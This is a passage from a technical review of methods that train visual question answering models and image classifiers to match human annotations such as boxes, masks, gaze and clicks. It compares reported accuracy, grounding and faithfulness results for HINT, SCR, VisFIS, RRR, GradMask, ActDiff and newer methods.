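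They therefore built readable feature vectors that encode each object's name, attributes and position, and corrected or added the relevant objects in the training data. They tested all models on uncorrected detector output, using questions with changed answer frequencies. They also reported a subset of test questions for which the detector had found everything relevant. These are the accuracies for UpDn:

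| Training features | Alignment loss | All OOD questions | Subset with complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | None | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| Detector | HINT | 41.8 | 54.8 |
| Detector | SCR | 42.9 | 56.1 |
| Corrected | None | 45.4 | 62.5 |
| Corrected | HINT | 46.5 | 64.2 |
| Corrected | SCR | 46.6 | 64.3 |
| Corrected | Attention | 46.8 | 66.2 |

The results support part of their argument. HINT and SCR made little difference or did harm with detector features, but both helped with corrected features. Most of the improvement, though, came from correcting the features, which added 6.6 points on the subset when training used no alignment loss. HINT added a further 1.6 points, SCR 1.8, and the simple attention loss that had failed in Selvaraju and colleagues' experiment 3.6. VisFIS, which also trains on altered images, added more than any of these.

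If it matters which regions the annotations mark, more accurate annotations should also help. When Reich and Schultz matched regions by content as well as position, accuracy on the subset rose by 2.2 points for the attention loss but only 0.7 for HINT. They did not train on inverted or random regions, so even the small gains from HINT and SCR could come from regularisation.

The benefit was also inconsistent across models and data. With LXMERT, a more powerful transformer model, HINT lowered accuracy on the subset from 69.9% to 67.7% despite corrected features, and SCR left it almost unchanged. On questions with the human mouse maps that HINT originally used, none of the methods helped consistently. The attention loss improved a measure of grounding there, but accuracy fell. Reich and Schultz blame that dataset's sparse object annotations and its questions, which rely more on common sense.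 Inaccurate features are a problem, but correcting them does not reproduce the gains of 7 to 10 points that the original papers attributed to grounding.

Later that year, Reich and Schultz (2024) reported in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* that an ordinary UpDn model answered 36% of VQA-CPv2 questions correctly with bad grounding and only 14% correctly with good grounding. Accuracy on VQA-CP is therefore poor evidence of grounding, whichever method produced it.

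They also built a test in which they replaced an object in the model's input, for instance a cat with a dog, and kept the question the same, so the correct answer changed with the object. UpDn answered 16.3% of these questions correctly, and 64.4% after training on corrected features, again without an alignment loss. The test and the corrected training data were both made by editing the same kind of readable features, so the gain may be smaller with ordinary image features.

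### Boxes in newer vision-language models

Researchers still train models to match annotated regions. *Attend to Evidence* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds an attention loss to reinforcement learning for vision-language models, which combine a large language model with image input. The loss applies only to responses with the right answer, and shifts attention in one middle layer towards boxes around the evidence. Average scores on eleven benchmarks were 2.5 to 3.1 points higher than with the same reinforcement learning alone.

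That comparison does not separate the effect of the boxes' content from other effects of adding a loss. Training on random boxes would test this. The loss also does not stop a model from relying on language priors. Hu and colleagues calculate the attention on each part of the image as a share of the image's total, so a model could match the boxes perfectly while attending very little to the image as a whole.

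A medical experiment comes closer to repeating the control. In *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available vision-language model, on questions about medical scans. In two versions, they added prompts asking for the coordinates of a box around a named organ or abnormality. One version learned from correct boxes and the other from shuffled ones. The accuracy figures below are for SLAKE, one of their two datasets.

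| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, closed questions | Recall, open questions | IoU of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 77.1 | 80.0 | no boxes |
| Answers and shuffled boxes | 79.7 | 80.3 | 0.021 |
| Answers and correct boxes | 78.4 | 83.0 | 0.390 |

Training on correct boxes greatly improved the model's ability to locate objects but made little difference to its answers. A second run trained on answers alone scored 80.1% on closed questions and 83.0% on open ones, so the three versions differ no more than two runs of the same version do. HINT and SCR act on the model's saliency, whereas this training acted on boxes that the model writes as text. A correct box therefore shows that the model can find the organ when asked, but not that it used that part of the scan to answer a question.

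## Training on altered images together with saliency maps

HINT and SCR act only on the model's saliency map, and their gains did not depend on which regions people had marked. *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) kept the losses on the map but also trained the model on altered images with some regions hidden. This method, Visual Feature Importance Supervision (VisFIS), improved accuracy with real annotations and lowered it with random ones. However, the model whose saliency best matched the annotations was not the most accurate.

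### Two losses on the answer and two on the map

VisFIS trains models such as UpDn, which receive an image as a list of detected regions. Each region gets an annotation score, and a threshold divides the regions into marked and unmarked. Ying and colleagues hide a region by replacing every number in its feature vector with −1.

Let f(x) be the model's probabilities for all possible answers. In x_M only the marked regions are visible, and in x_U only the unmarked ones. The question stays the same. The *sufficiency* loss asks for the right answer, y, from the marked regions alone:

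cross-entropy(f(x_M), y)

The *uncertainty* loss asks the model to spread its probability evenly over all answers when it sees only unmarked regions:

KL(uniform, f(x_U))

The other two losses use a saliency map, s. A region's saliency is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's logit with respect to its feature vector, and the whole map is scaled to length 1. The *invariance* loss penalises saliency on unmarked regions:

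Σ |s_r|, summed over the unmarked regions r

The *alignment* loss rewards a match with the annotation scores, e:

−cos(s, e)

The cosine is 1 when the two maps are proportional. VisFIS minimises a weighted sum of these four losses and the task loss.

For example, suppose an image has three regions and only the first is marked, so e is (1, 0, 0). With s = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the cosine is 0.6 and the invariance loss is 0.8. If training changes s to (0.96, 0.28, 0), the cosine rises to 0.96 and the loss falls to 0.28. Shrinking all the gradients by the same factor changes neither number, which removes one weakness of HINT's loss. But a common shift in the logits could still produce the better map without changing any answer.

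The sufficiency and uncertainty losses constrain the model's output, so changing the saliency map alone can't satisfy them, but they constrain it only on altered images. A model can answer correctly from the marked regions when nothing else is visible and still use the unmarked regions when the whole image is visible. It can also satisfy the uncertainty loss by becoming unsure whenever part of an image is hidden. UpDn seems to have learned to do this when Ying and colleagues trained it with the uncertainty loss alone. Its average confidence on unmarked regions fell from 55.17% to 4.16%, but its accuracy on marked regions also fell, from 48.82% to 10.75%. Adding the sufficiency loss penalises this behaviour.

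Heo and colleagues give a theoretical reason for training on altered inputs. For the Gaussian process described earlier, they prove that changing an irrelevant feature then changes the output by at most

2C × (α/β) × δ_max × f_max

Here δ_max is the largest possible change in the feature and f_max is the largest output. C is the greatest distance, along the irrelevant feature, from any input to the nearest input on which training has made the loss small. Better training coverage lowers C, so the model can ignore the feature without becoming very smooth (α/β close to zero).

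Coverage is hard to achieve when there are many irrelevant features. Heo and colleagues consider a case with D irrelevant features that each equal the label, and one relevant feature that equals the label plus noise with variance 1/K. If training adds random noise to the irrelevant features, a linear model gives the relevant one a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10, that is 0.5 for 10 irrelevant features and 0.1 for 90. The weight falls because the irrelevant features are noisy copies of the label, and averaging many of them cancels the noise. Their best results came from combining altered inputs with a gradient penalty, as VisFIS also does.

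### Real and random annotations

The main experiments used CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes with questions about simple objects. Its annotations are masks of the relevant objects, which the generating program supplies, so they stand in for human marks. Ying and colleagues changed the answer frequencies between training and the OOD test, much as in VQA-CP, and selected models on in-distribution data. These are the accuracies for UpDn:

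| Training | In-distribution | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only (baseline) | 71.37 | 36.80 |
| Randomly hidden regions, no annotations | 71.72 | 39.08 |
| HINT | 71.32 | 37.96 |
| SCR | 71.48 | 37.31 |
| Gradient penalty on unmarked regions | 71.22 | 37.54 |
| Gradient penalty and shuffled unmarked regions | 70.77 | 35.38 |
| Gradient penalty and noise on unmarked regions | 71.54 | 38.25 |
| VisFIS | 72.82 | 43.78 |
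| VisFIS, random annotations | 69.70 | 33.28 |

None of the five earlier methods did better on OOD data than hiding random regions, which needs no annotations. VisFIS beat random hiding by 4.7 points and the baseline by 7.0.

The size of the gain varied. On three other random splits of CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS beat the baseline by only 2.4, 2.6 and 3.4 points. It gained 3.1 points on GQA questions and 2.5 on VQA-HAT, which uses the mouse maps that Das and colleagues collected from people. VisFIS raised LXMERT's accuracy on CLEVR-XAI from 73.76% to 74.83%, barely above HINT's 74.56%.

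The random annotations gave the opposite result from the one Shrestha and colleagues found for HINT and SCR. For VisFIS, it matters which regions the annotations mark. But random annotations can also harm training. If one hides the cube in a question about the cube's colour, the sufficiency loss still penalises the model for a wrong colour, and the model can reduce the loss only by relying on answer frequencies or memorising the example. The 10.5-point gap between real and random annotations therefore includes this harm. The 4.7-point gain over randomly hidden regions is a better estimate of what correct annotations add.

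Ying and colleagues also randomised the annotations for one loss at a time and left those for the other three correct. The table compares the results with the effect of each loss on its own.

| Loss | OOD accuracy, this loss alone | OOD accuracy, VisFIS with this loss randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 40.91 | 36.70 |
| Uncertainty | 38.34 | 41.87 |
| Invariance | 38.88 | 44.20 |
| Alignment | 41.61 | 39.58 |

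Randomising the annotations removed the whole gain from the sufficiency loss but did no harm when used with the invariance loss, so the invariance loss may help through regularisation. The alignment loss did depend on its annotations, unlike HINT's loss, even though it acts only on the saliency map.

### Higher accuracy with lower overlap

Ying and colleagues measured plausibility as the rank correlation between the annotation scores and a saliency map, multiplied by 100. They scored each region by hiding all the others and recording the effect on the output, rather than by using the gradients that VisFIS trains. This makes it harder to raise the plausibility score by changing only the gradients.

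| Training | Plausibility | Accuracy, marked regions only | Confidence, unmarked regions only | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28.82 | 48.82 | 55.17 | 36.80 |
| Randomly hidden regions | 17.32 | 73.59 | 60.93 | 39.08 |
| Alignment | 37.20 | 61.19 | 64.22 | 41.61 |
| Sufficiency | 16.27 | 76.94 | 81.42 | 40.91 |
| Sufficiency and alignment | 35.73 | 78.55 | 80.02 | 41.63 |
| Sufficiency and uncertainty | 23.41 | 77.83 | 41.68 | 41.54 |
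| VisFIS | 22.67 | 76.65 | 43.64 | 43.78 |

Alignment alone raised both plausibility (the overlap score) and OOD accuracy. It also improved accuracy on the marked regions by 12 points, which suggests that the loss affected the model's predictions as well as its saliency map. This may be because the run used Expected Gradients, a sampling version of Integrated Gradients, which covers larger input changes than a gradient at a single point.

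But full VisFIS, the most accurate model, had lower plausibility than the baseline. Sufficiency with alignment and sufficiency with uncertainty had almost the same OOD accuracy, although their plausibility differed by 12 points. Someone who chose among these models by overlap would have picked alignment alone and lost 2.2 points of OOD accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because full VisFIS used plain gradients for its map losses.

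The low plausibility of VisFIS doesn't necessarily mean that it relied less on the marked regions. Hiding random regions during training, without using any annotations, lowered plausibility by 11.5 points. The plausibility measure hides nearly the whole image, so a model trained on such images may respond differently to the measurement.

The third column shows an accuracy-based sufficiency test, which keeps the regions that the *annotation* marks and counts right answers. The confidence-based sufficiency score introduced earlier instead keeps the regions that the *saliency map* ranks highest. VisFIS improved on both, and the fall in confidence went from 34.66 points to −0.30. But its comprehensiveness worsened from 47.56 to 29.51, so its maps were not clearly more faithful than the baseline's.

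Sufficiency training also had the unwanted effect of raising the model's confidence on the unmarked regions, which lack the relevant objects, from 55.17% to 81.42%. Adding the uncertainty loss reduced that confidence to 41.68%, which is still far from an even spread over all answers.

*CAMAL* (2026) trains attention on segmentation masks and reports consistent gains in alignment and faithfulness, but smaller gains in task performance that vary with context.

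### Plausibility and correct answers

Across the UpDn models trained on CLEVR-XAI, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14 ± 0.19, so the true correlation could be zero. Ying and colleagues then divided 4 million individual predictions from these models into three groups by how faithful the saliency map was, using the confidence-based sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. For sufficiency, the best group contained predictions whose confidence fell by less than one point when only the top-ranked regions remained, and the worst group contained those whose confidence fell by at least 25 points.

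Among predictions with faithful maps, those with more plausible maps were more likely to be correct. The fitted curve gave about a 90% chance of a correct answer for the most plausible maps and about 12.5% for the least plausible. Plausibility had almost no relationship with correctness when the maps were unfaithful. The same pattern appeared on the other datasets and with LXMERT, though it was sometimes weaker.

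This makes sense if the map shows which evidence the model used. If a faithful map highlights the wrong object, the model probably used that object, which usually leads to a wrong answer. The same highlight on an unfaithful map reveals little, because the model may have used the right object.

It also helps explain the weak correlation across models. In models with low average plausibility, 51% of the least plausible maps were in the worst group for sufficiency and 22% were in the best. In models with middling plausibility, 85% of the least plausible maps were in the best group. A model can therefore answer well despite having many implausible maps, if those maps do not show what it used to answer.

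Ying and colleagues suggest that annotations improve accuracy by making *faithful* explanations more plausible, but they say the trends are not necessarily causal. A question about one large, isolated object may be easy to answer and also produce a clear map, without one causing the other. And when a model answers wrongly because it used the wrong object, the implausible map reflects that mistake, so correcting the map alone would not correct the answer.

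The ablation is closer to an experiment on plausibility because it changes the training. Adding alignment to sufficiency more than doubled plausibility, from 16.27 to 35.73, while the average faithfulness scores changed relatively little. OOD accuracy rose by only 0.7 points. A larger gain would be likely if more plausible maps led to correct answers as directly as the curve for faithful maps suggests.

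### Later tests of VisFIS

Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, tested VisFIS on GQA by removing objects. They count an answer as well grounded if the model keeps it when only the relevant objects remain and changes it when only the irrelevant ones remain. A model that ignores the image would always meet the first condition but fail the second.

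| UpDn on GQA | Labels only | HINT | VisFIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all objects | 57.99 | 57.95 | 60.01 |
| Accuracy, relevant objects only | 58.51 | 57.88 | 63.71 |
| Accuracy, irrelevant objects only | 44.32 | 42.98 | 43.25 |
| Well-grounded answers | 25.44 | 26.03 | 32.58 |

VisFIS increased the share of well-grounded answers by 7 points, while HINT hardly changed it. This increase is better evidence that training changed what the model relies on than any overlap score would be. But VisFIS was trained on images with hidden regions, which may have given it an advantage in the test. It still answered 43.25% of the questions correctly without the relevant objects, only a point less than ordinary UpDn.

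The accuracy gains were less reliable in later work. With a larger training set from GQA, Reich and Schultz found that VisFIS raised UpDn's OOD accuracy only from 43.18% to 44.06% and lowered LXMERT's from 51.79% to 47.43%. The amount of data may partly explain UpDn's small gain, since this set had 580,000 training questions and Ying and colleagues had found the largest OOD benefits with 10,000 to 300,000. When Reich and Schultz corrected the object features in the training data, VisFIS improved UpDn by 3.3 points and LXMERT by 0.6.

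On VQA-HAT, VisFIS improved grounding without a clear gain in accuracy. With ordinary features, it raised the share of well-grounded answers from 20.5% to 30.7% on out-of-distribution questions for which the detector had found the relevant objects. Accuracy on these questions rose from 26.8% to 27.4%, well within the variation between training runs.

### Do tests of right reasons predict OOD accuracy?

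Developers cannot test a model on every kind of data it will meet. A test on familiar data that showed whether a model used the right evidence might help predict its performance elsewhere. Ying and colleagues examined three such tests. They measured accuracy on marked regions, confidence on unmarked ones, and invariance, which is the share of answers that stay the same when random unmarked regions appear alongside the marked ones.

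They fitted a statistical model to the results of 90 UpDn models trained on CLEVR-XAI, used it to predict the OOD accuracy of 10 others, and repeated this with 10,000 random splits. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual OOD accuracy.

| Information used for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on marked regions | 0.333 |
| Invariance | 0.157 |
| Confidence on unmarked regions | 0.021 |
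| In-distribution accuracy | 0.863 |
| In-distribution accuracy and all three tests | 0.852 |
| In-distribution accuracy and average confidence | 0.907 |

Adding the three tests to in-distribution accuracy made the predictions slightly worse, although it raised the correlation from 0.870 to 0.874 on the models used for fitting. The statistical model was therefore probably fitting noise. The tests also did not help on VQA-HAT or with LXMERT. On GQA they raised the correlation slightly, from 0.859 to 0.875. Ying and colleagues conclude that the tests still describe desirable behaviour but do not recommend them as measures of OOD generalisation.

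The tests other than OOD accuracy are open to doubt because they partly measure how a model handles hidden regions. Randomly hiding regions raised accuracy on marked regions by 25 points, although it gave the model no information about which regions mattered. Training directly for invariance on altered images produced the highest invariance score in the ablation, 93.12%, but the lowest OOD accuracy, 35.91%. The model that was most uncertain without the relevant objects also could not answer when they were present.

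OOD accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a model answers for the right reasons, as Reich and Schultz's VQA-CP results showed. On a GQA split with changed answer frequencies, correct but badly grounded answers likewise contributed 29.66 of UpDn's 44.60 points and 36.22 of LXMERT's 53.51. If most right answers on the OOD test don't require the right evidence, even a perfect test of evidence use might not predict the score. Reich and Schultz add that good grounding is not enough for a right answer, because the model also has to reason correctly about the visual evidence.

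Their object-swapping test depends much more on grounding. Badly grounded answers contributed only 3.70 of UpDn's 16.27 points on it. Repeating the prediction analysis with that test would help show whether the problem is in the right-reason tests or in the measure used to judge them.

In-distribution accuracy is not always a strong predictor of out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on coloured digits and found that the two rose together when few training labels were wrong. With many wrong labels, models that did better in distribution did worse on OOD data. Tests of evidence use could be more valuable in such cases, but Ying and colleagues' datasets were not of this kind.

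Grounding is more informative about individual answers. On an OOD split of GQA, Reich and colleagues found that ordinary UpDn gave 0.77 right answers for every wrong one when its grounding was good, and 0.43 when it was bad. In distribution, the ratios were closer, at 1.35 and 1.11. This suggests that bad grounding is a stronger sign of a wrong answer when the answer frequencies learned in training no longer help. The comparison is observational, though, so easier questions may account for some of the difference.

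## Image classifiers kept to a marked region

UpDn receives an image as a list of detected regions, but most image classifiers work directly on pixels. For these, the annotation is usually a mask, and training is meant to make the classifier ignore everything outside it. Researchers can test whether the classifier relies on the pixels outside the mask without using a saliency map, by changing those pixels or what they reveal about the label.

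### A patch that gives away the digit

The gradient penalty that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2017 is

λ Σ (A × ∂/∂x Σ log p)²

The inner sum adds the log probabilities of all classes, and the derivative measures how this sum changes with the brightness x of one pixel. A is 1 for pixels that the network should ignore and 0 for the rest. The outer sum covers all pixels of all training images. Adding the same amount to every logit cannot lower this penalty, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two classes, however, the derivative equals (1 − 2p) times the derivative of the difference between the logits, where p is the probability of one class. An image therefore adds nothing to the penalty when the network is undecided about it (p = 0.5), however much the pixels to be ignored affect the logits.

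The experiment used decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a patch in a corner of each image. In training, the patch's shade revealed the digit, since it equaled 255 − 25 × the digit. An ordinary network scored only 55% in testing. With the penalty applied to the patches, test accuracy rose to 96%, the same as that kind of network reached on ordinary digits.

Planting a shortcut in the images directly tests whether a classifier relies on it. The experimenters know which pixels carry the shortcut and can change them while keeping the digit the same, so a fall in accuracy is caused by changing those pixels. Since the measurement doesn't use a saliency map, training cannot improve the result by changing only the map. But the test covers only the planted shortcut, and decoy MNIST is an easy case because the patch is small and separate from the digit.

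Because ordinary validation data contains the same shortcut, Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the task loss and the penalty are about equal. With a much higher λ, the network did no better than random guessing.

They also recovered the lost accuracy without human marks. They trained one network on labels alone, then penalised a second one for gradients on the pixels where the first network's were largest. This worked because the first network relied on the patches and its saliency map showed them. When people mark the patches, a few marked images may be enough. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) put patches in all four corners, which lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 72.5%. Marking 189 of the 54,000 training images brought accuracy back to within 1.7 points of the original.

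### Chest X-rays with a misleading hospital or view

Shortcuts in medical images are rarely so easy to separate from the evidence. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) began by assuming that when a classifier generalises well, its saliency map highlights the right anatomy. They built three datasets, each with a shortcut, which they call a confounder.

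In the synthetic images, the network has to decide whether there is one cross or two. Each training image also has a small box in one of the bottom corners, and which corner it is in indicates the answer. In the test images, the corners are swapped.

In the *site* data, the task is to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections, PadChest and NIH. In training, 90% of the sick patients come from PadChest and 90% of the healthy ones from NIH. The test set reverses these proportions. The mask is a circle that excludes the edges of the image, where the two collections differ visibly.

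In the *view* data, the task is to detect pneumonia, and the confounder is whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. Again, 90% of the sick patients in the training set have one view, and 90% of those in the test set have the other. The masks are boxes around the signs of pneumonia.

Viviano and colleagues compared five ways of using the masks. RRR is the penalty of Ross and colleagues. GradMask takes the difference between the two logits and penalises its gradient outside the mask. The other three methods use a copy of each image with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. "Masked" training uses only these copies. ActDiff penalises the distance between the network's internal features for the image and its copy. The adversarial method trains the features until a second network can't distinguish the image's features from the copy's.

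AUC is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance. IoU measures the overlap between the mask and an equal number of top-ranked pixels. The table gives IoU for two saliency methods, the input gradient and occlusion, which blanks one square of the image at a time.

| Training | Site: AUC | Site: IoU, gradient | Site: IoU, occlusion | View: AUC | View: IoU, gradient | View: IoU, occlusion |
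|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Without a confounder, networks trained on labels alone had an AUC of 0.93 on the site task and 0.76 on the view task.

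If the healthy patients had the opposite mix of views, a network that used only the view would have a test AUC of 0.10. The ordinary network's 0.20 is not much higher. ActDiff raised the AUC to 0.68, close to the result without a confounder, although its saliency maps overlapped slightly less with the boxes. GradMask had the best gradient IoU but an AUC of only 0.49. That is no better than random guessing, as Viviano and colleagues note, but it is much higher than 0.20. GradMask probably reduced reliance on the view, though less than three methods that left the overlap unchanged or lowered it.

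The site results are more mixed. ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUC and IoU, while Masked training had the highest AUC but its maps were not consistently better. On the synthetic images, overlap and AUC rose together across training runs, but the Masked network generalised well even though its saliency map still highlighted the box.

Given these results, whether a saliency map has moved into the mask is not good evidence of how well the network will cope when the confounder changes. Masks may still be useful, since the methods with the largest gains all used them.

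However, the view scores leave little room for overlap to fall. If a mask covers a share q of the image, random pixels have an IoU of about q/(2 − q), which is 0.05 for a box covering a tenth of the image. Most of the view scores are near this level, and even the network trained without a confounder had a gradient IoU of only 0.17. The small drop in ActDiff's overlap therefore matters less than the rise of almost 0.5 in its AUC with no gain in overlap.

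It is also unclear how much of that rise came from ActDiff's penalty. When Viviano and colleagues searched a wider range of weights, the best weight (λ) for the view data was about 10⁻¹², with an AUC of 0.71. They suspect the penalty is strong even at tiny weights because the boxes are small, but a weight of 10⁻¹² should make it negligible. ActDiff's learning rate in this run was almost 600 times lower than the ordinary network's. Its network also processed the shuffled copies, which can affect the normalisation layers even without a penalty. Either difference might explain part of the gain. RRR hardly had a fair test on the X-rays with a confounder, because the weight selected in the search was the lowest available, 0.0001.

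The gains also depended on the validation data. Viviano and colleagues chose the weights using images in which the confounder was reversed. When they gave the validation data the same mix as the training data and set λ to 1, ActDiff's AUC on the view test was 0.33 and GradMask's was 0.37, no better than the ordinary network's 0.37. GradMask still had an AUC of 0.92 on the validation data, so a developer would have seen no sign of the problem. GradMask kept its advantage on the site data, with an AUC of 0.74 against 0.64.

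### Training against changes outside the mask

As in the earlier tanh example, a function can be flat at every training point and still change greatly between them. Decoy MNIST would allow this because its patches have only ten shades, 25 grey levels apart. A network could use the patch to predict the digit and incur no penalty if its response were flat at each shade and jumped between shades.

Heo and colleagues therefore train the network to give the right answer when the pixels outside the mask change. Their loss for one image is

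ℓ(f(x), y) + α × max ℓ(f(x + εm), y), with every |ε| ≤ κ

where ℓ is the task loss and m is 1 on the pixels to ignore and 0 elsewhere. The maximum is over all changes ε no larger than κ, so the second term is the loss under the most harmful change to those pixels. Like the VisFIS losses on altered images, it constrains the network's answers, but only for changes within the limit κ.

Finding the most harmful change exactly is impractical, so Heo and colleagues compare three approximations. The simplest averages the loss over random noise. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a harmful change in small steps, with no guarantee of finding the worst one. Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates the range of values each layer could take and penalises an upper bound on the loss, but it works poorly in large networks. They also combine PGD and IBP with the gradient penalty.

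| Training | Decoy digits, accuracy | Plant leaves, worst class | Skin lesions, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 15.1 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise | 29.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| PGD | 67.6 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| IBP | 68.1 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| PGD and gradient penalty | 96.9 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| IBP and gradient penalty | 96.9 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

These decoy digits are harder than those of Ross and colleagues. The decoy fills half the picture and can be on either side. In the test it always indicates a wrong digit, so a network that always followed it would get every answer wrong.

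The gradients help explain why the combined methods did so much better on this task. The gradient penalty alone reduced the typical gradient on the decoy to 0.0023, compared with 6.7 after IBP training. But it also shrank the gradient on the digit, so the decoy's gradient was still 26% as large as the digit's, compared with 5% after IBP training. The two networks were almost equally accurate. Combining the methods made both the decoy's gradient and its ratio to the digit's gradient low.

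In the leaf images, the task is to recognise diseased plants, and the network can take a shortcut by relying on the nutrient solution in the background. The test replaces the background with a constant colour. Heo and colleagues acknowledge that any method that steers the network away from the background can do well on such a test.

The skin lesion results are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. Half of the images of harmless lesions contain a coloured patch, so an ordinary network tends to treat the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer. It correctly classified 55.9% of the harmless lesions without a patch and 79.6% of the cancers. With PGD and the gradient penalty, these figures were 69.6% and 70.4%. The average of the two rose only from 67.8% to 70.0%, because most of the reduction in false alarms was offset by more missed cancers. With the gradient penalty alone, the average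 fell to 65.2%. Adding a patch to images of cancer would show more directly whether the networks still relied on patches.

Heo and colleagues ran a more direct test on six classes of everyday photographs, with masks marking the relevant and irrelevant regions. They added noise to each kind of region and compared the effects, using a score that is higher when a network depends less on the irrelevant regions. PGD with the gradient penalty raised this score from 47.9 to 65.0, while accuracy fell from 96.4% to 94.6%. The gradient penalty alone raised the score to 52.5 and lowered accuracy to 88.3%.

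### Removing and inserting pixels

*CAMAL*, from May 2026, returns to training the saliency map itself. Its alignment loss is β − α, where α is the average Grad-CAM saliency inside the mask and β is the average outside. The loss therefore rewards saliency over the whole object, even when a small part, such as a bird's beak, is enough to identify it.

The experiments covered six networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, on three datasets: breast ultrasound scans, pet breeds and flowers. Across all 18 combinations, IoU ranged from 1.8% to 14.4% with ordinary training and from 33.9% to 80.8% with the masks. For a ResNet-18 on the pet dataset, it rose from 10.8% to 67.2%.

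*CAMAL* then tests the maps' faithfulness with gradual versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The removal test blacks out pixels in order of saliency, and the insertion test starts from a black image and restores them in the same order. The area under the confidence curve was 13.6% smaller for removal and 6.4% larger for insertion than with ordinary training. Both changes are improvements, but modest compared with the rise in IoU.

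The headline claim of more than 35% better faithfulness comes from a comparison with a different baseline, which trains Grad-CAM on regions suggested by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. These regions are often fragmented or wrong, and the resulting maps had IoUs of only 1.8% to 12.5%.

According to *CAMAL*, recent work on attention supervision had not included such quantitative tests of faithfulness. This may be true of the CLIP-based methods it discusses, but Mathew and colleagues had reported removal tests for hate speech classifiers in 2020, and Ying and colleagues did so for VisFIS in 2022.

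These tests remove the pixels that each network's own map ranks highest, so they do not show whether the networks rely more on the object. Removing the annotated object from both networks' images would test that.

The accuracy results suggest that the content of the masks explains only part of the benefit. Averaged over the 18 combinations, accuracy was 85.6% with ordinary training, 87.5% with the CLIP regions and about 88.7% with the masks. The CLIP regions often missed the object, yet training with them gave more than half of the gain. They are an imperfect control because they are not random, but the pattern resembles the gains that other alignment losses achieved with random marks. These figures come from held-out images of the same datasets, with no planted shortcut.

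### New images that share only the marked rule

*Machine Learning from Explanations*, published in July 2025, tests whether a network relies on the annotated feature by changing the pictures while keeping the annotated difference between the classes. In one dataset, simple drawings of foxes have triangular heads and those of cats have round ones. The annotation is a small square around the tip of the triangle or the arc of the circle. After training the network, the researchers removed the other shapes from the drawings, leaving only triangles and circles. A network that had learned the marked difference should still tell them apart.

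The method alternates between two steps. The first trains the whole network on the labels. The second records the network's internal features when it is given only the marked part of each image, then adjusts a single extra layer so that the features from the full image resemble the recorded ones. Like ActDiff's, this objective applies to features, so a better saliency map alone cannot satisfy it.

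| Trained on | Tested on | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 foxes and cats | Triangles and circles | 58.7 | 61.6 | 77.2 |
| 500 foxes and cats | Triangles and circles | 76.4 | 79.5 | 89.0 |
| 1,000 foxes and cats, 9 to 1 | Triangles and circles | 83.4 | 82.4 | 82.5 |
| 100 triangles pointing up or down | Pentagons cut from triangles | 67.3 | 60.5 | 85.5 |

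The gains were large for small, balanced training sets, but there was no gain with 1,000 images when one class outnumbered the other nine to one. Because the new images keep the annotated rule and remove other cues, these results are better evidence of what the networks rely on than an overlap score is. But the networks may simply have learned the task better from few examples. Comparing them with networks trained on randomly placed marks would help separate the two explanations.

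### Shortcuts inside the mask

A mask cannot exclude a shortcut inside the marked region, such as the colour of the digits in ColorMNIST. In the pneumonia data, when the X-ray view correlated with the diagnosis, the average X-rays of sick and healthy patients differed in the lungs as well as the shoulders and torso. A box around diseased lung tissue therefore also contains signs of the view.

A network can learn to detect a pattern inside the mask and then respond to the same pattern elsewhere in a test image. Viviano and colleagues suggest that this may explain why saliency often stayed outside the masks.

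The skin lesion photographs have a similar problem. Heo and colleagues noticed that images with a coloured patch consistently show the lesion at a smaller scale. This may make them easier to classify even without the patch. Accuracy on these images was 96.5% for the ordinary network and 98.8% after training with PGD and the gradient penalty. A network that ignores the patch could still use the lesion's scale as a sign that it is harmless, and a mask over the patch does not prevent that.

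Testing on data where the relation between the confounder and the label is reversed reveals such a shortcut wherever it is in the image. But someone first has to suspect the confounder, such as the hospital or the view, and have a record of it for each image.

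## Vision models trained on human gaze and clicks

A segmentation mask covers a whole object, but people often recognise an object from a few of its parts. Clicks and eye movements can show which parts. In a 2026 gaze experiment, shuffling the recordings between examples removed nearly all of a model's agreement with where people look but did not change its accuracy.

### The ClickMe game

In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) collected clicks through an online game called ClickMe. Players saw photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and brushed the mouse over the parts that best identified the object. A neural network received only those parts, and the round ended when it recognised the object or after seven seconds. The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images. They mostly chose the faces of animals and parts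 such as wheels and cockpits.

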